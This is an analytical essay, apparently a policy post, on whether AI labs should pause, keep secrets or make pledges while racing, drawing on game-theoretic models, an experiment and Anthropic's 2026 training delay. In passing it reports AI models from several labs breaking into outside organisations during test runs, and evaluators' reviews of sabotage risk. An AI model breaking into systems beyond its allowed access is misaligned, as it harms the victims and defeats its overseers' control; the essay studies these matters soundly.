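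Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that only the most capable system matters. A firm in second place then removes no risk by pausing, and a leader removes it only until another firm catches up. This assumption is closer to the truth when the danger comes from abilities that only the most advanced model has. But if any careless lab can cause a catastrophe with its own models, each lab that slows down helps.

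### Whether rivals speed up

A pause would do less good, or even do harm, if rivals reacted by going faster. In Gan's model, each lab that survives the takeoff has a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. When one of N equal labs slows down slightly, the others speed up if Π/B is below N(N − 2) and slow down if it is above. The threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, so for a given Π/B, rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more labs.

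When one lab falls behind, each of the others has a better chance of winning, and in a closer contest a month's head start improves a lab's odds by more. This encourages the others to hurry. But a lab with a better chance of winning also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it more reason to be careful. This incentive to be careful is stronger when the prize is large.

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, which is the threshold. A small slowdown therefore has no effect on rivals, while the large ones in the table make them slow down too. If the prize were slightly smaller, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. Nobody knows the real ratio of the prize to B, so we can't use the model to predict how OpenAI or Google would react to a short delay by Anthropic.

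Nearly stopping limits how much damage the rivals' reaction could do. Suppose one lab nearly stops and both rivals respond by putting 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. By Gan's figures, the risk would be about 68%, still below 75%. If the lab had only halved its research share to 25%, the same reaction would have raised the risk to about 77%. A moderate slowdown can therefore do harm in this model, unlike a drastic one, but only if rivals react very strongly.

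Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge by all the labs to slow down would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. He adds that the White House accord on AI safety, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed. His pessimism about pledges depends on assuming that each lab picks one research share for the whole takeoff and can't react later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other, and each can start racing if the other does. In the middle regime, this threat can keep both pacing without any law.

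### An experiment on falling behind

Both models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played a simple AI race online. Each person played a company competing with one other player. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, 2 or 2.4 units a round instead of 0.6 or 1.

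The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for someone who had played Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for someone who had played it less often.

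Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The findings about race position come from analyses they ran afterwards, so those findings are more likely to be due to chance.

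The clearest of these findings is that, among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 84% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each additional step of lead. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

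If labs behaved like these players, a pause by one would make its rival less inclined to rush, so the rival's response would not make the pause harmful. The greater worry would be that the lab that paused might cut corners to catch up once it had fallen behind. A six-week delay followed by a hurried training run could be worse than no delay.

Unlike in the real race, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A lab that causes a catastrophe also harms its rivals and everyone else, so it has less reason to hold back than the players had. The regressions also show only which choices were correlated, not what caused them.

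### What would make a pause harmful

Neither model supports Anthropic's claim as it stands, but both leave out factors that could make it true. For example, the lab that pauses may be safer than the labs that overtake it. Who leads would then matter, and a pause would make a careless lab more likely to lead.

An invented extension of Gan's model illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose the takeoff carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, followed by a later risk of 10% if the careful lab leads and 30% if one of its two rivals does. If all three arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance of leading, and the later risk averages 23.3%. If the careful lab arrives six weeks late, its chance of leading falls to 31% by Gan's contest formula, and the average later risk rises to 23.8%. But the delay also makes the lab's own takeoff safer, which lowers the takeoff risk by about one percentage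 point. The total chance of catastrophe falls from 80.8% to 80.2%, so the delay is still worthwhile.

The answer changes if the careful lab was hardly dangerous to begin with. If its rivals' work produced all of the takeoff risk, the delay would remove none of it, and the overall chance would rise from 80.8% to 80.9%. With these numbers, the delay does net harm only if the lab's development is less than about 15% as dangerous as Gan assumes. A lab that uses this argument must therefore be much safer than its rivals while it develops its models, as well as a better company to have in the lead.

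The incidents of 2026 don't show a difference of that size. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, Meta reported one such case, and OpenAI's system broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A company that tests more or looks harder will find more incidents, so these counts are poor evidence about which lab is safest, and anyone who thinks Anthropic is several times safer than the others needs other evidence.

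The rival that matters may also be abroad. Amodei sees the threat from authoritarian states as a reason not to stop, but not as a reason against slowing down. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's latest essay, Amodei thinks that there are other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

A pause could also do harm if the lab lost the influence that Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on. This would make catastrophe more likely only if the delay made the lab lose its lead, the lab's influence on rivals came from that lead, and the practices they would have copied would have reduced the risk more than the delay did.

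Anthropic's history is some evidence against this. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably gave up much of its lead by holding back Mythos, yet OpenAI matched its commitment on embedded evaluators only a few months later. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead many times, and that its record still supports the overall strategy. If he is right, the company's influence has survived several delays. A pause of a year or more might be different, because a lab that far behind would also lose the revenue that pays for its safety research.

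### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced on 30 November 2026, is a limited form of unilateral restraint. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it would last until at least January. Scripps News adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help research later ones. Amodei called the delays costly. He said that no safety incident had caused the six-week pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

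In Gan's model, a month of delay is worth having only if people learn something about safety in the meantime, so what Anthropic does with the time matters. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company also trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal, and it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

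Anthropic could have moved the engineers and still trained the model on schedule, so not all of the benefit of their work came from the delay. But a company can more easily spare people from a training run it has postponed.

The delay is also shorter than six weeks. Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If it made up half, the model would arrive three weeks late. The safety benefit would then be smaller, and Anthropic would lose less of its lead.

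UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a rule for the industry, and attributes the difference to competition and investors. Acting alone, the company has therefore adopted roughly a sixth to a quarter of its own proposal. Gan's hurdles suggest why a lab might sincerely want a short wait for itself and a longer one for the whole industry. Labs can all accept a longer wait under a common rule because none of them loses ground by waiting, whereas a lab acting alone loses ground with each extra day.

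A two-week wait probably sets Anthropic back by less than two weeks. According to UNN, evaluators at METR found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If researchers had no AI help for two weeks, they would get about half as much done and lose roughly a week of progress. But they can keep using the older models, so they lose less than that. The wait may still be useful, because it gives people time to examine a new model before it influences the next one.

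### How rivals have responded

OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal rather than a delay. UA.News reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. Limits on future systems require no sacrifice from OpenAI now, so the proposal is weak evidence of whether the company would match a slower pace. Google's support for pacing dates from before the delay. Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was among the executives who backed Amodei's call for slower frontier development in September. He too endorsed a general aim, which demands much less of a company than postponing a model.

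Labs had already paused some work earlier in the year. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, which made it the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause. Later that month, according to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about safety.

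These pauses fit the pattern in the experiment, where people were more careful after their opponent had been careful. But both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations, and each might have paused for that reason whatever the other did. Distinguishing imitation from a shared cause would require a case where a lab slowed down without a problem of its own.

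Anthropic's November delay is closer to such a case for its rivals, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. If OpenAI or Google postponed a training run in the following months without an incident of their own, that would be some evidence that labs follow each other's restraint. If one of them brought a launch forward to win customers while Anthropic's new models were unavailable, that would support the fear that rivals speed up. A change of a few weeks either way would prove little, because outsiders rarely know the original schedule and training runs slip for ordinary reasons.

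It is also hard to measure how much the delay hurt Anthropic. UNN reports that Anthropic's shares had fallen below the $83 offering price in the week before the announcement, so a low price afterwards doesn't by itself show that investors reacted badly to the delay. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that aren't obvious. If the company would have had to postpone the model anyway, for instance because its new computers weren't ready, we can't learn from the delay how much ground a racing lab will give up for safety.

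## Keeping some things secret

Labs keep their schedules and unreleased models secret, and an ideal safety lab would have secrets too. A lab practices selective secrecy when it withholds some information from some audiences but otherwise keeps competing. Whether this makes a racing lab safer depends on what it hides and from whom.

### What labs hide, and from whom

Hiding model weights from thieves is the simplest case. An ideal lab would do it because a thief could run the model without the lab's safeguards. A race makes this protection more valuable, if anything. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states competing for dangerous technologies, a state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader, provided the two are no more than moderately hostile or the state behind isn't very capable. Stolen weights would let it catch up immediately. Security could do harm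 if it led a lab to train something it would otherwise not have dared to build, but its direct benefit is large and easy to see.

Hiding research findings from rivals is harder to judge. An ideal lab would publish a better way to test models for hidden dangers and keep quiet about a cheaper way to train stronger ones. If every lab kept to a safe pace, publishing the training method would do less harm, because nobody would use it to go faster. In a race, rivals would use it at once, so a lab has both a stronger public-spirited reason and a stronger selfish reason to withhold it. Outsiders can't tell which reason the lab is acting on. A lab can also use unpublished findings to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes avert a race by sharing other technical discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue the dangerous one, but it can't offer discoveries it has already published.

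A lab may also hide how capable its models are. An ideal lab would disclose this, because others can't otherwise check its pace. In a race, rivals who hear the news might speed up out of fear, or they might give up. Some companies want them to give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons why firms reveal their progress, including to show strength and to drive cautious competitors out of the race. A lab that boasts about a new model may therefore be competing rather than being open.

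Finally, a lab can hide its internal models and its accidents from governments and the public. An ideal lab would tell governments nearly everything, though it might keep the details of an unpatched security hole from the public. A racing lab has more to lose by telling them, because bad news can bring regulation or scare off investors. But governments have less time to react in a race, so they need the news sooner.

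### When rivals know who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked whether competing teams are more dangerous when they know each other's strength. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

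A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so cutting corners gains a team little.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety. A lab can be in this position when it knows its budget but not whether its approach will work. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e, the difference between succeeding and watching a rival succeed. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when

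s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this is above 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. The most capable team always wins in this case, so the outcome is dangerous only when even the best team is weak.

If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses safety s = Δ/e, where e is the enmity, because this is the highest level at which the second team won't try to overtake it. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to try. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety would be 0.1.

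For two teams, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. But a real lab knows something about its own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. At an enmity of one half, sharing capabilities is safer than keeping them secret until μ reaches about 1.67, and more dangerous above that. At full enmity, sharing makes no difference until μ reaches 1, and is more dangerous above that.

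When capabilities are private, the race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, whereas when they are public, it is dangerous if the teams are close in capability. The order changes because, as the range of capability widens, it quickly becomes rare for both teams to be weak, but more slowly becomes rare for them to be close.

This is a real argument for hiding capability levels, but it compares a world where every team's capability is public with one where none is. It doesn't show what happens when a single lab reveals its own. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win, so even a tiny lead is worth a large sacrifice of safety.

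### How much the race leaves to luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer at m = 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95%.

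When luck matters, cutting corners improves a state's odds less. Two states that know they are close respond to this by becoming much safer. If they don't know how close they are, they respond less, so the danger falls more slowly.

Nobody has measured how much a lead in the race between AI labs improves a lab's chance of winning. In Gan's calibration, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the commercial prize only 55% of the time. If a lead matters that little in the real race, the case for hiding capability levels is probably weak, though the two models measure a lead in different units.

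Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States saw that it was narrowly behind and launched its own four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. These cases suggest that secrecy helps when rivals are close.

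Secrecy can also do harm when one rival is far ahead of the other. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to the earlier overestimate. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the overestimate can't explain most of them. A clearer example is Albert Einstein, who later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

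In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work is dangerous too. If neither side knows its capability, both invest less in safety, because each side's precautions prevent only part of the danger. This kind of race is closer to the situation in 2026, when several companies' models broke into other organisations during tests.

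### Hidden progress and pacing

Knowledge has the opposite effect in the model of two firms and a rising safety threshold, because a firm might pace only as long as it believes its rival is pacing too. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to firms that can hide their progress. Each firm develops an AI model internally and releases it after a fixed lag, L. Until then, the rival can't see the AI model, and it brings neither profit nor risk. Both firms begin by pacing, and each plans to race as soon as it sees the other has sped up.

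A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L during the lag L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. The cheating firm keeps its higher profits until a disaster ends them. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 gives the longest lag, L*, at which the gain from cheating is still too small to break the pacing.

Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, as in their earlier example, with a discount rate of 3. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever the released models are above the threshold. The limits are then:

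| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, because pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The lag before a rival reacts affects whether a firm races only when the hazard is intermediate. When the hazard is low, racing is worthwhile even if the rival reacts immediately, so openness can't preserve the pacing. When it is high, racing wouldn't be worthwhile even if the rival never found out. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the cheating firm would gain a lead that raises its profits by about 36% compared with a tie, just enough to make up for the added danger.

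These lags are measured in abstract units of time, not months. In 0.61 units, a racing firm would more than triple its profits if its rival stood still. We therefore can't say whether a gap of four months between internal and released models, for example, is too long. Openness also doesn't guarantee pacing, because at any lag both firms may race if each expects the other to.

### Why both results can be true

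In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. Teams therefore can't use knowledge about each other to enforce restraint, and they learn from it only how close they are. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model start even and know it, so they already have the information that is most dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*. Neither firm knows what the other is doing now, and because they can respond, they could use that knowledge to enforce restraint.

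Whether a lab should reveal its capabilities therefore depends on whether labs are pacing or could start to. Where pacing is possible and the hazard is intermediate, a long enough lag makes pacing break down. Where labs will race anyway, revealing capabilities can add to the danger. In the last row of the table for two teams, it raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. This supports critics of partial imitation, because a racing lab that copied the ideal lab's openness about its capabilities could do harm, even though the same openness would help keep a group of pacing labs honest.

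What the labs know also affects whether they can reach an agreement that changes their situation. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies an agreement under which the winner of the race gives part of its profits to good causes. Suppose two fully hostile firms each pledge half, and consider the spending on those causes only 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formulas, this cuts the effective enmity from 1 to 0.56. When μ is 2 and everyone knows everything, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 25%.

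Bova and colleagues also find that firms that know each other's capabilities will often accept a wider range of such pledges than firms that don't. Information that makes a race more dangerous can therefore make it easier to agree on safer terms. That doesn't help if the firms learn the information but don't reach an agreement.

Imperfect information can also keep a race going when both sides would rather stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm can stop for good, and when the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If neither can reliably see whether the other has stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in.

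### Publishing every finding

Gan considers what would happen if every lab published all of its capability findings at once, so that all of them worked from the same frontier. According to Gan's Proposition 3, the labs would then slow to the pace of a common rule, even though each was still pursuing its own interest.

Publication ends the contest, because a lab that discovers something moves its rivals forward as much as itself and can't get ahead. It also makes each lab weigh the benefit of speed against the danger as the whole industry would. On a shared frontier, one lab's research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, so its benefit from speed shrinks in the same proportion as its share of the hazard.

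In the calibration, removing only the contest would lengthen the takeoff to 55 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 12%. Full publication would lower that chance to 6%, the same as under the common rule.

Partial publication restores some of the contest between labs. If labs published after a six-month delay, one lab could be up to six months ahead of the others. By Gan's contest formula, a six-month lead gives one of three labs a 44% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. Private research outside the shared frontier also gives labs a reason to speed up. A lab that published alone would get neither benefit, because its rivals could use its findings while keeping their own secret. The contest would continue, with the more open lab further behind.

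Gan mentions that published findings would also reach foreign rivals but leaves them out of the model. A company abroad could use the findings, publish nothing in return and revive the contest. The model also leaves out misuse, because Gan takes the danger to be misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Instructions for building a model that is good at breaking into computers would also help criminals, who have no stake in the industry's survival to make them careful. The proposition is therefore a good reason to doubt that secrecy about findings always makes a race safer, but it does little to show that a racing lab should publish everything.

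### Restricted releases and the gap behind them

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but, as Axios reported in September, reserved its most powerful cyber functions for a small group of testers. Such limits are meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities.

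An ideal lab would do something similar, since the same function can protect a hospital's computers or shut them down. In a race, the protection probably won't last as long, because it ends when another company releases a comparable model without the limits. A restricted release can still do a lot of good in that time if the defenders use it well, but otherwise it only postpones the attacks.

When a lab restricts a release and announces that its model is too dangerous for general use, rivals learn how far it has got, as the Americans learned of Soviet progress from Sputnik. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lag covers both the delay before rivals see a model and the delay before it starts to earn money and create risk, because both delays end on the same day. With a restricted release, rivals learn about the model early, which makes secret racing harder, while most of the public waits for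 access.

A model that stays entirely inside the company is more worrying. If a lab postpones a release but keeps developing at full speed, the gap between its internal and public models grows. Rivals may then find it harder to see what the lab is doing, even if the pause looks cautious to the public. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models and OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra could both widen this gap, depending on how much each company also slows its internal work.

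Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model is harmless and useless until its release, and neither assumption fits the labs of 2026. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered happened during test runs, so a model can do damage before any customer uses it. Unreleased models are also useful to the companies that own them. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A lab with a strong hidden model can use it to build the next one faster, so its secret lead may grow. Cheating would then be more tempting than Fudenberg and Koh's analysis implies, and the longest lag compatible with pacing would be shorter.

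### The Medicare breach

OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. None of the arguments for hiding capability levels from rivals applies to this delay, because a company can tell a government in confidence, without publishing anything that would help or alarm a competitor.

A company may have legitimate reasons to briefly delay a public announcement of a breach. It may need time to find out what happened, and an announcement before the hole is repaired could invite other attackers. These reasons don't justify a delay in telling the victim, which usually most needs to know because it can close the hole, look for other damage and warn the people whose records are at risk.

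Harm here means a higher chance of catastrophe, and it is harder to say whether such a delay causes that. Losing medical records is serious but not a catastrophe in this sense. The more relevant danger is that governments will learn too slowly what AI systems are doing. If officials hear about a break-in weeks late, other companies may keep running similar systems with the same fault in the meantime. If Australia would have responded the same way to an earlier warning, the delay would have caused nothing worse than embarrassment. It would have done harm if an earlier warning would have led Australia or others to fix a weakness that later contributed to a catastrophe.

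Racing makes this kind of secrecy more tempting, because the company has investors to reassure and rivals that would benefit from its embarrassment. It also makes the secrecy more harmful, because the government has less time to respond before the next, more capable model. An ideal lab would report such incidents promptly, and a racing lab has no obvious safety reason to do otherwise.

### Evaluators who can keep a secret

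A lab can hide something from its rivals without hiding it from everyone. Embedded evaluators could see the lab's internal models and report on them without publishing the weights or the research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR could shorten or remove the lag between internal progress and public knowledge, making pacing possible in more circumstances.

The evaluators needn't reveal everything they see. Suppose two labs agreed on a pace, and the evaluators told each lab only whether the other was keeping to it. Each lab would learn quickly if the other started racing, which is what Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to know. But it wouldn't learn exactly how close the other was, which can make the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cut corners. The labs could still infer something about each other from the agreed pace and from released models, but less than from a full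 report.

METR has already done part of this job with written reports, which can tell readers who can't see a deleted passage whether the deletion matters. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine human control, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covers what Anthropic cut from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on an earlier review of Anthropic's analysis of automated research. For that earlier review, METR saw five passages that the public could not, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

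This works only if the evaluators can find out what the lab would rather not tell them. METR (2025) based an earlier review partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which Anthropic supplied. METR acknowledged that it had to trust many of the company's claims and that a determined developer could have gamed the process. Employee-like access should help because evaluators can look at things that nobody has selected for them, although even employees don't automatically see every training run.

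Evaluators also need to be allowed to report to someone outside the lab, because otherwise they do nothing about its secrecy towards governments. An evaluator who knew about an incident like the Medicare breach and had the right to contact the affected government could have shortened the delay.

Giving outsiders access also gives secrets another way to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they got no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that works inside several labs would be an attractive target. A lab can reduce this risk by letting evaluators study a model on the lab's machines instead of sending them the weights, so the risk of a leak is a better reason to give access carefully than to refuse it.

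The benefit for pacing also depends on whether other labs do the same. If only Anthropic had evaluators, OpenAI would soon know if Anthropic started racing, but Anthropic would know no more about OpenAI than before. OpenAI could still build a secret lead, so the temptation that breaks pacing would remain. So it matters whether OpenAI carries out its matching commitment and whether other companies follow the White House accord, which according to Amodei advocated similar steps across the industry.

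## Making commitments and keeping them in part

A commitment differs from good conduct alone because other people rely on it. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators could change what other people do before any evaluator arrives. Anthropic may become more willing to slow down, and a legislator may see no need to make evaluators compulsory. Evaluators admitted without an announcement could have caught the same faults, but nobody could have made plans that depended on them.

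People plan around a lab's promises, so keeping a promise does more good than acting the same way without one, and breaking it does more harm. People can safely rely on the ideal safety lab's commitments because they are binding. A racing lab can make the same promises without being bound by them, and keeping them gets harder whenever a rival catches up.

### Five options

A lab considering a costly precaution can make no pledge, or it can pledge to take the precaution and then keep or break its word. It can also pledge openly to take the precaution only if its rivals do, or announce the precaution as a goal and report its progress without promising to get there. Many real pledges fall between kept and broken. A half-kept commitment is a public pledge that a company honours in part, weakens later, or drops when it becomes costly.

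An invented example shows how much depends on what other people believe. Suppose the expected harm from a lab's work (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) is 100 with no law and no precautions. A law alone reduces the total harm to 50, including the law's own burdens. A kept pledge alone reduces it to 10. With both, the total is 30, because the law adds its burdens but prevents little harm that the pledge hasn't already prevented.

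A legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that the lab will keep its pledge. Without a law, the legislator expects a loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. With a law, the expected loss is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34. The legislator therefore drops the law.

If the true chance is only 30%, the expected cost without the law is 73. Had the lab made no pledge, the legislator would have passed the law and the cost would have been 50. The pledge therefore does harm, even though a lab that sometimes keeps its pledge behaves better than one that never takes precautions. If the legislator had judged the lab correctly and passed the law, the expected cost would have been 44. The harm comes from misplaced trust, since an unreliable pledge still lowers the expected cost if everyone knows how unreliable it is.

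A pledge isn't always harmful when the legislator trusts it too much. The legislator drops the law if they believe the pledge is more than about 71% reliable, but the result is worse than having no pledge only if its true reliability is below about 56%. At 60%, the loss is 46 without the law and would have been 38 with it, so dropping the law was a mistake, but the outcome is still slightly better than if the lab had promised nothing. Trusting the pledge too little does less damage. If the pledge is 80% reliable and the legislator passes the law anyway, the loss is 34 instead of 28.

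| Option | Total cost in the example |
|---|---|
| No pledge | 50, because the law passes |
| Kept pledge | 10 if the legislator trusts it, 30 if the law passes anyway |
| Broken pledge | 100 if the legislator trusts it, 50 if the law passes anyway |
| Pledge conditional on rivals | 10 while the condition holds, 50 if it visibly fails and the law passes |
| Goal that the lab has a 30% chance of meeting | 44, because the law passes |

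A conditional pledge is useful only if people can tell whether it applies. Suppose there is an even chance that rivals will be careful enough to trigger the pledge. If the legislator can tell whether they are careful enough, and can pass the law in time when they aren't, the average loss is 30. If the legislator can't tell but knows the odds, the law passes regardless and the average loss is 40. If the legislator wrongly assumes the pledge applies, the average loss is 55, which is worse than with no pledge.

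The lab with the goal behaves just like the lab with the 30% pledge, but the cost is 44 instead of 73 because the legislator keeps the law. This comparison is a little unfair to pledges, because a promise can also change how the lab behaves. Staff can cite it in an argument with their managers, and journalists can ask about it. Suppose that promising doubles the chance that the lab takes the precaution, from 30% to 60%. If the legislator still overrates the pledge and drops the law, the cost is 46, slightly more than the 44 with the goal. If the legislator judges the pledge correctly, the cost is 38. A firm promise is therefore better than a goal when it improves the lab's conduct and people don't trust it too much.

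### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case for following a pledge over time because the company publishes every version and a list of changes. The policy dates from September 2023, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026. It began as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

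According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later put this more plainly, calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

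The pledge seems to have changed what Anthropic did. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to comply with the ASL-3 standard. It activated those safeguards in May 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much of this work Anthropic would have done without the policy, but a company that has publicly said it can't launch a model without certain safeguards has a strong reason to finish them.

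Anthropic had also been loosening the policy since 2024. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits to finishing one round of tests three days late in the first year. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop.

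Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it argued that the danger from weapons-making came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee. That is plausible, and none of these changes looks disastrous by itself. But someone who had relied on the 2023 text would have had to keep rereading the policy to know what Anthropic was still promising.

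### What replaced the pause

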